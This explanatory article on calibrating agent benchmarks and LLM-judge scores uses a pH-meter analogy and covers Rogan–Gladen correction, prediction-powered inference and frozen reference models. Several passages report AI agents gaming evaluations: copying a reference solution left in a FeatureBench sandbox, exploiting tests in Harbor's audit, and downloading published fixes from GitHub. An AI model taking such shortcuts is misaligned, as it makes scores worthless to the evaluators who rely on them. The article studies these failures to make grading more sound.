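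A reference solution sets a minimum for a task's resource limits. If the known solution runs out of memory, the limit is too low for anyone who solves the task that way. The maintainers raised such limits to at least 1.5 times what the solution and the tests had needed. A slower but valid approach may still exceed the time limit, which continues to affect scores after the repair.

The largest changes came from the most common class. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, mainly because of repairs to the tests. One of these tasks, which asks for a file that works as both C and Python code, went from 5% to 80%. Agents had often written valid solutions that the tests rejected. A reference solution may not reveal this kind of defect, because the author had that solution in mind when writing the tests.

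### Why a failed check calls for a repair and not a formula

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. The empty submission passes 8 of them, the reference solution fails 5 others, and a model passes 60. Suppose also that every submission passes those 8 tasks and fails those 5. Then 8 of the model's 60 passes were automatic, and it solved 52 of the 87 sound tasks, or 59.8%.

The score doesn't measure how the model would do on working versions of the other 13. It might solve none or all of them, so its true total out of 100 is between 52 and 65.

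It is tempting to treat the two scripts as buffers and draw a line through them. Over the whole benchmark the empty submission scores 8 and the reference solution scores 95, so the corrected score would be

(60 − 8) / (95 − 8) = 52 / 87 = 59.8%

This is the same fraction as before, and it is correct for the 87 sound tasks. Reporting it as 59.8 out of 100 is misleading, because that assumes the model would solve the broken tasks as often as the others. Broken tasks may be harder than average. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the task authors had rated 19 of the 28 as hard. If the model could solve only 2 of the 13 broken tasks, its true total would be 54.

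The formula has a worse problem when the verdicts are not forced. Suppose the model passes only 5 of the 8 tasks that an empty submission passes, because it makes a change it should not in the other 3. It also passes 1 of the 5 tasks on which the reference solution fails, because the tests are right and the stored solution is wrong. The model has then passed 54 of the 87 sound tasks, or 62.1%, but the formula still gives 59.8%. The formula can even give an impossible score. If the reference solutions all passed in τ-bench airline, the GPT-4o agent's corrected score would be (35 − 38) / (100 − 38), or about −5%.

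Leaving out the 13 tasks avoids this, since the evaluator counts the passes among the other 87. But it leaves a smaller and possibly different benchmark. Princeton's agent leaderboard, HAL, has a cleaned version of the τ-bench airline tasks, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*. It omits tasks with faults such as wrong answer keys or booking dates already in the past, and only 26 of the original 50 remain. Each task is now worth almost four points, so chance has a bigger effect on the score.

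Repairing a task keeps the ability it was meant to test in the benchmark, and is the better choice when someone can establish the correct behaviour. There is often more than one way to repair a task. Before Terminal-Bench 2.1 came out, the company Z.ai had published its own corrected version of the benchmark. Where an instruction and a test disagreed, Z.ai changed the instruction to state what the test checks. The maintainers of 2.1 more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues argue that Z.ai's method makes the task easier by giving the agent part of the solution.

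A repair is what metrologists call an adjustment, so both scripts should run again afterwards. The repaired benchmark also needs a new version number, because its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

Some tasks should pass when the submission is empty. FixedBench consists of 200 software tasks in which the reported bug no longer exists, so the correct response is to leave the code unchanged. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Coding Agents Are “Fixing” Correct Code* (2026), every major coding agent gets more than a third of them wrong. τ-bench similarly includes tasks that the agent should refuse. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that the policy requires a refusal in many τ²-bench tasks, and that scoring the outcome of these tasks gives different results from scoring the behaviour. A harness that removed every task an empty submission passes would no longer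 test whether agents know when not to act.

For such tasks, the evaluator has to decide what else a good response contains. A customer-service agent should look up the ticket and tell the customer why there will be no refund, and a grader can check for both. If the task requires only leaving the code alone, the evaluator should publish the empty submission's score as a baseline next to the models' scores. On FixedBench that baseline is 100%, so a high score means little unless the same agent also fixes real bugs.

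### Faults that both scripts miss

A harness can grade a reference solution and an empty submission correctly and still misgrade some of the many other right and wrong responses it could receive. Similarly, a pH probe can read correctly in two buffers and be wrong between them because its response isn't linear.

Graders sometimes reject valid solutions that the test writers did not foresee. Shi and colleagues describe a task from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs, in which the tests check for exact labels and log messages that are missing from the instruction. The reference solution can contain those strings because its author knew them, but another programmer would have to guess them. In CRUST-Bench, which asks agents to translate C programs into Rust, the tests are written for one handwritten interface, so they reject correct translations that use a different one.

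Other graders accept wrong work. In KernelBench, the task is to write fast code for graphics chips, and the grader compares the code's output with that of PyTorch, a standard library, on random inputs. PyTorch is the reference solution and passes. Zhu and colleagues found that some tasks compute a quantity that random inputs barely affect. One task averages the output of the softmax function, whose values always add up to 1, so the average is the same whatever the input. Code that returned that constant would pass. After adding test cases, they found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

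The check can also miss a wrong answer key, because the reference solution may contain the same error as the tests. *AGIBenchmark* reports that all 861 of its automatic checks passed, but acknowledges that agreement between a scorer and its own reference solution shows only internal consistency. Its developers therefore wrote a separate scorer to compare with the first.

Harbor's audit of difficult tasks gives an idea of how common such faults are. The team started with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 that leading agents solved in at most a third of attempts. An AI auditor, which saw the tests, the reference solution and other evidence, cut these to 307. Fourteen human reviewers then reviewed those and rejected about a third. That share is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. Keeping tasks that agents usually fail raises it, because this also keeps tasks that nobody can pass, but the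 AI auditor had already removed many faulty tasks, which lowers it.

The team repaired what it could and released the remaining 82 tasks as Harbor-Index. One repair was to FeatureBench, where the agent's sandbox contained a clean copy of the reference solution and stronger models copied it. Running the reference solution and an empty submission would not have revealed this problem, because the first would still have passed and the second would still have failed.

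Afterwards an AI judge reviewed 1,414 attempts and upheld about 97% of the verdicts. It flagged 9 passes in which the agent had exploited the tests and 39 failures that it blamed on the tests or the infrastructure. The 97% makes the grading look more reliable than it is, because most attempts were plain failures, which are easy to grade. The 9 flagged passes were 6% of the 143 that the harness recorded. If all 39 disputed failures were correct solutions, there would be 173 genuine solves, 21% more than the harness recorded. Even after several rounds of repair, the grading errors could be large compared with the best agents' scores, which were all below 30%.

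Adding test submissions that fall between a reference solution and an empty one can find some of these faults. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a set of 110 video-game software tasks, ran every reference solution twice, and all 220 runs passed. Its developers also graded deliberately broken copies of the solutions, which the tests should fail. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research assistance, an empty delivery should score near zero. A polished delivery with invented content, which is a harder test for the grader, should score clearly below real attempts.

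Chen tested the checks by adding known defects to τ-bench's scorer and two other scoring programs. Eight checks, three of them with known answers, together caught 54 of the 57 cases in which a defect could make a visible difference. None of them caught a scorer that matched numbers too leniently.

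## Correcting a grader from answers of known correctness

Evaluators can fix a fault in a grader's tests or code, but better instructions only reduce a judging model's errors. The model will still pass some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Evaluators can count these errors on answers that people have already marked, then use the counts to correct the score. For a judge that gives only a pass or a fail, the arithmetic is the same as for a pH meter calibrated with two buffers.

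### Two sets of answers as two buffers

Two rates describe such a judge. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers that it passes. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose a model's true accuracy is θ. The judge passes a fraction q₁ of the right answers and a fraction 1 − q₀ of the wrong ones, so the raw score p should on average be

p = q₁ · θ + (1 − q₀) · (1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) · θ + (1 − q₀)

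This is a straight line in θ. The offset, 1 − q₀, is the score of a model that gets everything wrong. The slope, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is also called Youden's J.

A set of answers that people know to be wrong has an accuracy of 0, and the judge's pass rate on it gives the offset. A set of known right answers has an accuracy of 1, and the pass rate there is q₁. Solving the line for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

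Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judging models. Each term has a counterpart in the two-buffer equations:

| pH meter | Judge | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| pH of the first buffer, pH(S1) | Accuracy of the known-wrong set | 0 |
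| Voltage in the first buffer, E(S1) | Pass rate on the known-wrong set, 1 − q₀ | 0.30 |
| pH of the second buffer, pH(S2) | Accuracy of the known-right set | 1 |
| Voltage in the second buffer, E(S2) | Pass rate on the known-right set, q₁ | 0.90 |
| Practical slope, k′ | q₀ + q₁ − 1 | 0.60 |
| Voltage in the sample, E(X) | Raw score, p | 0.60 |
| pH of the sample, pH(X) | True accuracy, θ | 0.50 |

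The signs differ only because the voltage falls as pH rises, while the score rises with accuracy.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. A raw score of 0.60 is halfway between 0.30 and 0.90, so the true accuracy is 0.50. A raw score of 0.75 is unchanged by the correction, since (0.75 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.75. At that accuracy, the errors cancel because the judge wrongly passes 7.5% of all answers and wrongly rejects another 7.5%. The raw score is too high below 0.75 and too low above it. The judge also understates the differences between models. Two models with these raw scores appear to be 15 points apart, but the real gap is 25.

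The judge's pass rate changes linearly with the model's accuracy, while the electrode's response is only roughly linear and bends at the ends of the scale. The judge's overall pass rate is an average of its pass rates on right and wrong answers, weighted by the share of each. The relationship is therefore linear as long as the judge passes the model's right and wrong answers at the same rates as those in the known-right and known-wrong sets. These sets also cover the full range of possible samples, since their accuracies are 1 and 0.

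Judges fall much further short of the ideal slope than pH electrodes do, though. The judge in the example has 60% of the ideal slope of 1, whereas USGS would not use a pH electrode with less than 95% of its ideal slope.

Some judges give grades instead of a pass or a fail. For these, Lee and colleagues build a matrix of how often the judge gives each grade to work that deserves each grade. They then invert the matrix instead of dividing by the slope, as the simple version does. They simulated 1,000 conference papers on a six-grade scale, with a judge that favoured the middle grades. The judge gave about 312 papers a "weak accept" when 250 deserved one, and the correction reduced this to about 265. Six grades involve 30 separate error rates, compared with two for pass or fail, so the evaluator needs many more marked answers.

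### How a shallow slope inflates the uncertainty

In the pH example, the voltage readings contributed almost nothing to the uncertainty. A judge's readings are much noisier because each one is a proportion counted on a limited number of answers. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected accuracy as approximately

Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

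Here n is the number of the model's answers that the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of known-wrong and known-right answers. The first term is the chance variation in the test itself. The other two come from the reference sets. The known-wrong term is larger when more of the model's answers are wrong, and the known-right term is larger when more are right.

With 1,000 test answers and 100 in each set, the example's corrected score is 0.50 ± 0.10 at 95% confidence. The raw score would be 0.60 ± 0.03, a narrower interval that excludes the true accuracy. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with the same numbers of answers, 10,000 times at each of 21 accuracies. The intervals around the corrected score contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Those around the raw score almost never did, except at a few accuracies.

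The formula divides every term by the square of the slope. An error of one point in the raw score becomes 1.7 points when divided by a slope of 0.6, and five points when divided by a slope of 0.2. A judge with q₀ and q₁ both at 0.6 has a slope of 0.2, and the same number of answers would give a result of 0.50 ± 0.37.

When the slope is zero, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, and no formula can recover the accuracy. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found something close to this when they replaced a judging model with its next version, Mistral-Small 3.2. The new version gave the same score to 93% of 300 machine-learning research proposals. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so the comments gave no reason to suspect the scores. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores.

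Lee and colleagues estimate that a correction needs about 200 marked answers, split into two equal sets, to give an interval less than 0.1 wide when the raw score is 0.30 and the supply of test answers is unlimited. This case is favourable because, with this judge, a raw score of 0.30 means a true accuracy of 0, and the interval can't extend below 0. By the variance formula, a raw score of 0.60 needs about 640 marked answers for the same width.

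The two sets need not be the same size. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of labels (human verdicts on single answers) is

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) · √κ · m₁, where κ = (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)

The evaluator first labels about ten right and ten wrong answers to roughly estimate the judge's error rates, then divides the remaining labels by a rule. The rule gives more labels to the kind of answer that the judge gets wrong more often and that the model gives more often. For the judge in the example and a total of 200 labels, the split is 107 wrong answers and 93 right ones at a raw score of 0.60, and 160 wrong and 40 right at 0.30. The rule is an approximation for judges whose accuracy on each kind of answer is close to 1. It also assumes that the evaluator can choose how many wrong answers to label, which is difficult when the wrong answers can't be identified before labeling.

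The people who supply the 200 labels could instead mark 200 of the model's own answers, chosen at random, and report the share that are right. At an accuracy of 0.50 that gives ± 0.07, which is better than the corrected judge's ± 0.10. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise. If its two rates are equal, both must be above about 0.85, and even then it is more precise only for models with accuracy in the middle of the scale. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' responses, and none qualified, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of model responses, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough. Stronger judges should qualify more often.

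The better argument for the two reference sets is that they can be reused. If the judge has the same error rates on every model's answers, the same 200 labels can be used for every model it grades from then on.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the opposite approach and uses labels from the model under test. People mark a random sample of that model's answers, the judge grades the same sample, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error from the raw score:

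θ = p − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict)

Each verdict counts as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Suppose the judge passes 120 of 200 sampled answers, and people find that 100 of the 200 are right. The judge's verdicts are 0.10 too high on average, so subtracting 0.10 corrects a raw score of 0.60 to 0.50.

In pH terms, this is a calibration with one buffer. It corrects the offset but assumes a slope of 1, while the real slope in the example is 0.6. The wrong slope causes little error here because the buffer is a random part of the sample, so the two differ only by chance.

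*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses a hypothetical example to show why the judge need not be unbiased. A student tests whether an instruction to write plainly improves an AI system's feedback. The judge gives longer texts higher scores, and plain writing is shorter, so the scores show no difference. PPI can correct this even if the student never learns that length is the problem, because the labelled sample measures the judge's error whatever its cause.

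A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ:

θ = h + λ · (p_test − p_sample)

Here h is the share of the sample that people mark right, and the bracket is the judge's pass rate on the remaining answers minus its pass rate on the sample. With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. PPI++ picks the λ that minimizes the variance of the estimate, and in the example that λ is about 0.52. For a very poor judge, λ moves towards zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels instead of becoming unstable.

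The table applies the published variance formulas to the example judge and a model with a true accuracy of 0.50. Every method has 200 labels, and those that use the judge also have its verdicts on 1,000 other answers.

| Method | Whose answers people label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | The model under test | ± 0.069 |
| PPI | The model under test | ± 0.068 |
| PPI++ | The model under test | ± 0.057 |
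| Rogan–Gladen | Any model on which the judge errs at the same rates | ± 0.103 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using labels for fewer than 50 votes per comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals gave almost no information.

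PPI loses its advantage when the labels come from a different model. Suppose the evaluator subtracts the same 0.10 from the score of a second model, whose raw score and true accuracy are both 0.75. The corrected score is 0.65, which is too low. In pH terms, the buffer is at 0.50 and the sample is at 0.75, so the error in the slope is multiplied by the 0.25 between them. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct value of 0.75.

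*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the PPI++ formula, when used with another model's labels, gives a result that is wrong on average unless λ is set to 1 divided by the slope. With that value, the formula becomes Rogan–Gladen and has the same form as the pH equation, with the other model's labelled answers as the buffer S1. Sharing labels between models therefore makes the estimate unstable at low slopes, whichever formula the evaluator starts from.

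### Samples that differ from the buffers

A pH meter can read both buffers correctly and still be wrong in the sample, usually because of the liquid junction potential at the porous plug. Ions diffuse through the plug in both directions at different speeds, so the voltage there depends on which ions are present. Calibration absorbs whatever this voltage is in the buffers. When a different liquid takes their place the voltage changes, and the meter treats the change as a difference in pH. Buck and colleagues write the full equation with an extra term:

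pH(X) = pH(S1) − [E(X) − E(S1)]/k′ − [Eⱼ(X) − Eⱼ(S1)]/k′

Eⱼ is the junction potential. Dividing a difference of about 0.6 mV between sample and buffer by the slope of 59 mV gives the 0.010 in their uncertainty estimate. Nobody can measure a single junction potential, so the technician leaves the term out of the calculation and allows for it in the uncertainty. Filling the reference electrode with concentrated potassium chloride, whose two ions move at nearly the same speed, keeps the potential small and fairly constant. Even so, Buck and colleagues limit their recommendations to dilute solutions in water and exclude natural waters and biological measurements.

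A good reference here needs what clinical chemists call commutability. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification*, call a reference material commutable if a given amount of a substance in it produces the same response as that amount in a patient's sample (wording slightly simplified). They stress that a material is commutable only for particular pairs of measurement methods.

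Many materials are not commutable, meaning they do not behave like patients' samples when measured. *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* compared control materials on five portable glucose meters. Controls made from whole human blood behaved like patients' samples on three or four of the meters, depending on the concentration. Commercial controls and pooled serum either failed the test or gave inconclusive results on all five. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* reports that official guidance requires a check for commutability, but laboratories do not routinely make one. The virus in that standard comes from tissue culture, because patients' samples are hard to obtain in sufficient quantity, and it behaved differently in whole blood.

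Correcting a judge's scores this way assumes that it makes errors at the same rates on the labelled answers as on the new model's. Suppose two models each have a true accuracy of 0.50. The evaluator labels some of the first model's answers and finds that the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones (q₁ = 0.9) and rejects 70% of the wrong ones (q₀ = 0.7), which corrects the model's raw score of 0.60 to 0.50. The second model's wrong answers are more persuasive, and the judge rejects only half of them. Its raw score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, which the first model's calibration changes to (0.70 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.67. With 1,000 test answers and 200 labels, the calculated interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.76 and excludes the true 0.50. The correction has widened the false gap between the models from 10 points to 17.

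Fiedler gives the general formula for this transfer error. If q₀ and q₁ are the judge's true rates on the new model, and q₀′ and q₁′ are the borrowed ones, then

error = [θ · (q₁ − q₁′) − (1 − θ) · (q₀ − q₀′)] / (q₀′ + q₁′ − 1)

Like the junction term, it is a mismatch divided by the slope. The mismatch is about 1% of the slope for a pH meter and 17% in this example.

Dividing by 0.6 to correct for the broken extractor that dropped minus signs was the Rogan–Gladen correction with q₁ = 0.6 and q₀ = 1. It failed on the second model because fewer of that model's right answers were negative, so the extractor's sensitivity was 0.67 instead of 0.6.

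Several results suggest that judges' error rates change with the material. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 had a slope of 0.46 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.14 when the opponent was Qwen3-235B, although some of that difference is due to chance because there were so few labels. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked 21 judges on three benchmarks, and some moved by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another. The same study found almost no bias towards long answers in any of the judges, so this familiar cause of variation may now matter less.

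Another risk of artificial reference answers is that a judge may grade them differently from ordinary ones. Zhang and Yang measured how much stricter the judge Gemma 4 was than Gemma 3. The difference was 0.30 standard deviations on 48 reference proposals assembled for the purpose, and 0.11 on 220 ordinary proposals, where the interval included zero. This is weak evidence, because the two intervals overlap and the results on the two sets were consistent for a pair of Qwen judges, but it is still a reason for caution about making known-wrong answers by planting errors in right ones. Planting errors takes little effort, but a judge may find them easier or harder to spot than the ones models make by themselves.

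### A comparison with the wrong sign

Lee and colleagues' proof requires the judge's error rates to be the same on the labelled answers and the new ones. They acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could break this assumption. Fiedler tested using labels from one model to correct the score of another.

The test used MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. It has an answer key, so each model's true accuracy was known. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions were used for calibration and the rest for testing.

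| Subject | Judge | Slope on Gemma 3 | Slope on Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.142 | 0.184 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.393 | 0.486 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.342 | 0.446 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.366 | 0.428 |

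Both judges had a lower slope on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's in all four subjects. The difference was largest in biology, mostly because sensitivity was lower. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's right answers there but only 75% of Gemma's.

Fiedler then treated Qwen as an established model with labels and Gemma as a newcomer without any. Gemma was in fact the better of the two at biology, by 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these results:

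| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key (truth) | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 | |
| Raw score | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | 0.575 | 0.577 | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | 0.806 | 0.665 | +0.142 | +0.090 to +0.195 |

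The raw difference between the models already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction made it two and a half times as large. When two models share a calibration, subtracting their scores cancels the offset and leaves the raw difference divided by the slope. The correction can therefore only widen the gap, not change which model ranks first. With the other judge, the shared correction gave −0.218.

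Using each model's own labels removed the confident mistake, but the slope for Gemma was only 0.094, so the Rogan–Gladen interval was more than one unit wide. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the difference, and its interval also excluded the truth. This is probably because PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions when the judge is this poor, and those questions were a single random third on which Gemma may have done unusually well and Qwen unusually badly.

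The judges may be better than these slopes imply. They graded the reasoning, while the answer key covered only the final letter, so a judge that rejected faulty reasoning was marked wrong if the model had guessed the right letter. The judges also had no answer key, though many judges in practice have one. The shared correction still fails, because a calibration made on a model that guesses poorly will be wrong for one that guesses well.

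Mathematics was a milder case but in some ways a more worrying one. The true difference between the two models was only 0.003. Mistral Large's slopes for the two models were not clearly different either, since the interval for the difference included zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −0.156 to −0.030. PPI++ with each model's own labels gave a difference of less than one point.

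### What labels for every model cost

Fiedler recommends labeling answers from every model under comparison, publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and slope for each model, and preferring PPI++. At 200 labels per model, comparing ten models requires 2,000 labels, while a shared calibration would need 200.

An evaluator who tries to save some of this work by first checking whether the judge's error rates differ between models still needs labels from each model, and small samples miss differences that matter. With 100 known-wrong answers from each of two models, the check would usually miss a difference between a specificity of 0.7 on one and 0.6 on the other. For the judge in the example and a model with an accuracy of 0.50, that difference shifts the corrected accuracy by 0.08.

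Lee and colleagues suggest a middle course of estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, then correcting within each group. This accounts for differences between models that come from answer length, but not for differences nobody has thought of. Each group also needs its own labels.

When people are already labelling some of each model's answers, the judge's verdicts on other answers make the accuracy estimate more precise. By Chen and colleagues' formula, for a model with an accuracy of 0.50, 200 human labels plus the example judge's verdicts on 1,000 more answers are as precise as about 290 human labels alone. If the judge were right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, the combination would be as precise as about 615 labels. At 65%, it would be as precise as about 215, and the judge would hardly be worth running.

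When a provider withdraws or updates a judging model, the evaluator can reuse the same labelled answers to measure the replacement's error rates without any further human work. A new model under test does require more human work, because nobody has marked its answers yet.

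## Using a frozen model as the reference for the whole pipeline

Scripted submissions and marked answers each test only some parts of a harness. A frozen reference model exercises every part in one run, so the evaluator can rerun it whenever the harness may have changed.

### What has to stay fixed

Freezing a model starts with its weights, the numbers it learns in training. It is safest to use a model whose weights the evaluator can store, since a provider can change a hosted model without notice. Companies that serve models often round the weights to a lower precision to save memory, and the rounded model may answer differently. The same weights may also produce different answers under another version of the serving software, the program that loads the model and generates its text.

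Sampling settings can have a large effect on a model's score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2 showed no clear difference, solving 63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at 0. A check with DeepSWE-preview would therefore reveal that a new version of a harness had reset the temperature to 0 by mistake, but a check with Devstral-2 would not.

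The prompt and the scaffold also have to stay the same, unless the evaluator wants to test them. Replacing the researchers' own minimal scaffold with R2E-Gym, which has more features, lowered Devstral-2's score from 63.5% to 34.9% but raised Qwen3-32B's from 16.4% to 23.9%.

If the evaluator freezes part of the pipeline along with the reference model, running that model can't reveal faults in the version of that part used for other models. For example, a laboratory that runs its reference model on an old copy of the serving software, and the models under test on a new copy, will miss any fault in the new one. The evaluator therefore has to decide in advance which parts belong to the reference and which to the harness.

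A frozen model's recorded score came from an earlier harness, so the model is more like a bottle of river water that the technician measured last month and kept than a buffer of known pH. A different reading today shows that something has changed, but two equal readings could both be wrong. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), agents with web access downloaded the published repair from GitHub in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network. If they had kept one as a reference, the first run in which agents couldn't download the repair would have looked like a fault.

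### Moonshot's reference scores for Kimi

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many other companies serve them. After it released K2 Thinking, users reported odd benchmark scores. Moonshot traced many of these to wrong sampling settings, but it also found widespread differences between its own service and other companies'. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the company's response, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it released with the K2.6 model. The verifier's six checks keep the model and the questions fixed and test the serving software.

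| Check | What it tests | Faults it targets | Score on Moonshot's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Limits on settings such as temperature | Settings that the service ignores or fails to enforce | All tests must pass |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, in five minutes | A broken image pipeline | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision | Questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
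| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics with long answers | Faults in the memory of earlier text, and lost precision | 98.4 |
| ToolCall | When the model calls a tool, and in what format | Errors that build up in agents | Compared request by request |
| SWE-Bench | Complete coding tasks | Faults anywhere in an agent's run | Not listed |

Moonshot also publishes the settings behind the three scores. The temperature is 1.0 throughout, and the output limit ranges from 16,384 tokens for OCRBench to 98,304 for AIME. One pass through the checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A company could run them before each release, but hardly after every code change. The check closest to a full agent evaluation, SWE-Bench, is not public because it depends on a sandbox, so other companies cannot run it.

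The tool-call check is older than the rest. A tool call is a model's request to run a program such as a web search. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* explains how the company sent 4,000 requests to each deployment and compared its decisions with those of the official service. Precision is the share of the deployment's tool calls that the official service also made. Recall is the share of the official service's tool calls that the deployment also made. The score combines the two:

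F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

When Moonshot reran its own service against the recorded answers, K2 Thinking averaged 76% and the earlier K2-0905 averaged 84%. Both models generate words partly at random, so the same input doesn't always lead to the same decision. A perfect copy of K2 Thinking would therefore score about 76% rather than 100%. Moonshot accepts scores above 73% for K2 Thinking and above 80% for K2-0905. In tests in November 2025, two of 13 outside deployments of K2 Thinking and two of 14 of K2-0905 fell below these limits.

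vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows what such a check can find. An engineer ran K2-0905 on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and got 218 valid tool calls where Moonshot's service had produced 1,286. There were three faults:

- vLLM left out a setting that adds a marker for the start of the model's turn. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
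- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the prompt template then printed the list's code in the middle of the prompt.
- vLLM expected every tool call to have a label of the form "functions.search:2". When the model wrote "search:2", the program that reads the calls crashed and discarded a valid one.

The engineer could not locate the faults from a low count of tool calls. Building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished text straight to the model made most of the failures disappear, so the first fault had to be in the step that builds the prompt.

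| | Moonshot's service | vLLM before the fixes | vLLM after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

The post's text gives the final number of valid calls as 971, but either figure is more than four times the number before the fixes. The F1 score rose to 83.57%, almost the same as the 84% the official service scored when compared with itself, so the model on vLLM was now calling tools about as appropriately as the official service.

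Many of the remaining 318 invalid calls were to tools that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's service blocks such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked, so the official figure of zero invalid calls measures the model and the Enforcer together. Someone who wants to know how Moonshot's product behaves should count vLLM's 318 errors as a fault in the serving software, but a researcher studying the weights could equally say that those errors are the model's real behaviour, which Moonshot's service hides.

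### One model under six resource limits

Evaluators can also use a frozen model to measure how much a deliberate change to the harness affects scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes an experiment that began when Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official ranking. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the containers, the isolated environments in which agents work. Each task specifies an amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system treated this amount as a strict maximum and stopped any container that exceeded it, even briefly, while the system behind the official ranking allowed short overruns.

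Anthropic then ran one Claude model, with the same tasks and agent program, under six resource settings ranging from exactly the specified amount to no limit. Container errors fell at every step, from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points overall.

Extra resources first prevented crashes, and then also helped the agent solve more tasks. Between the specified amount and three times that amount, errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score moved no more than chance would explain (p = 0.40), because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the amount and no limit, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes can account for at most 1.6 points of that rise, so the rest must come from tasks that the agent could now solve because it had more resources.

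In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which works when memory is plentiful. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The memory limit therefore partly determines which approach succeeds.

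Up to about three times the specified amount, extra memory mostly fixes problems with the harness. Beyond that, it changes what the benchmark measures. Testing with a frozen model can't show which limit is correct, because that depends on whether the benchmark should reward using less memory. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher cut-off, chosen so that scores at the two differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a cut-off at three times the specified amount meets that criterion.

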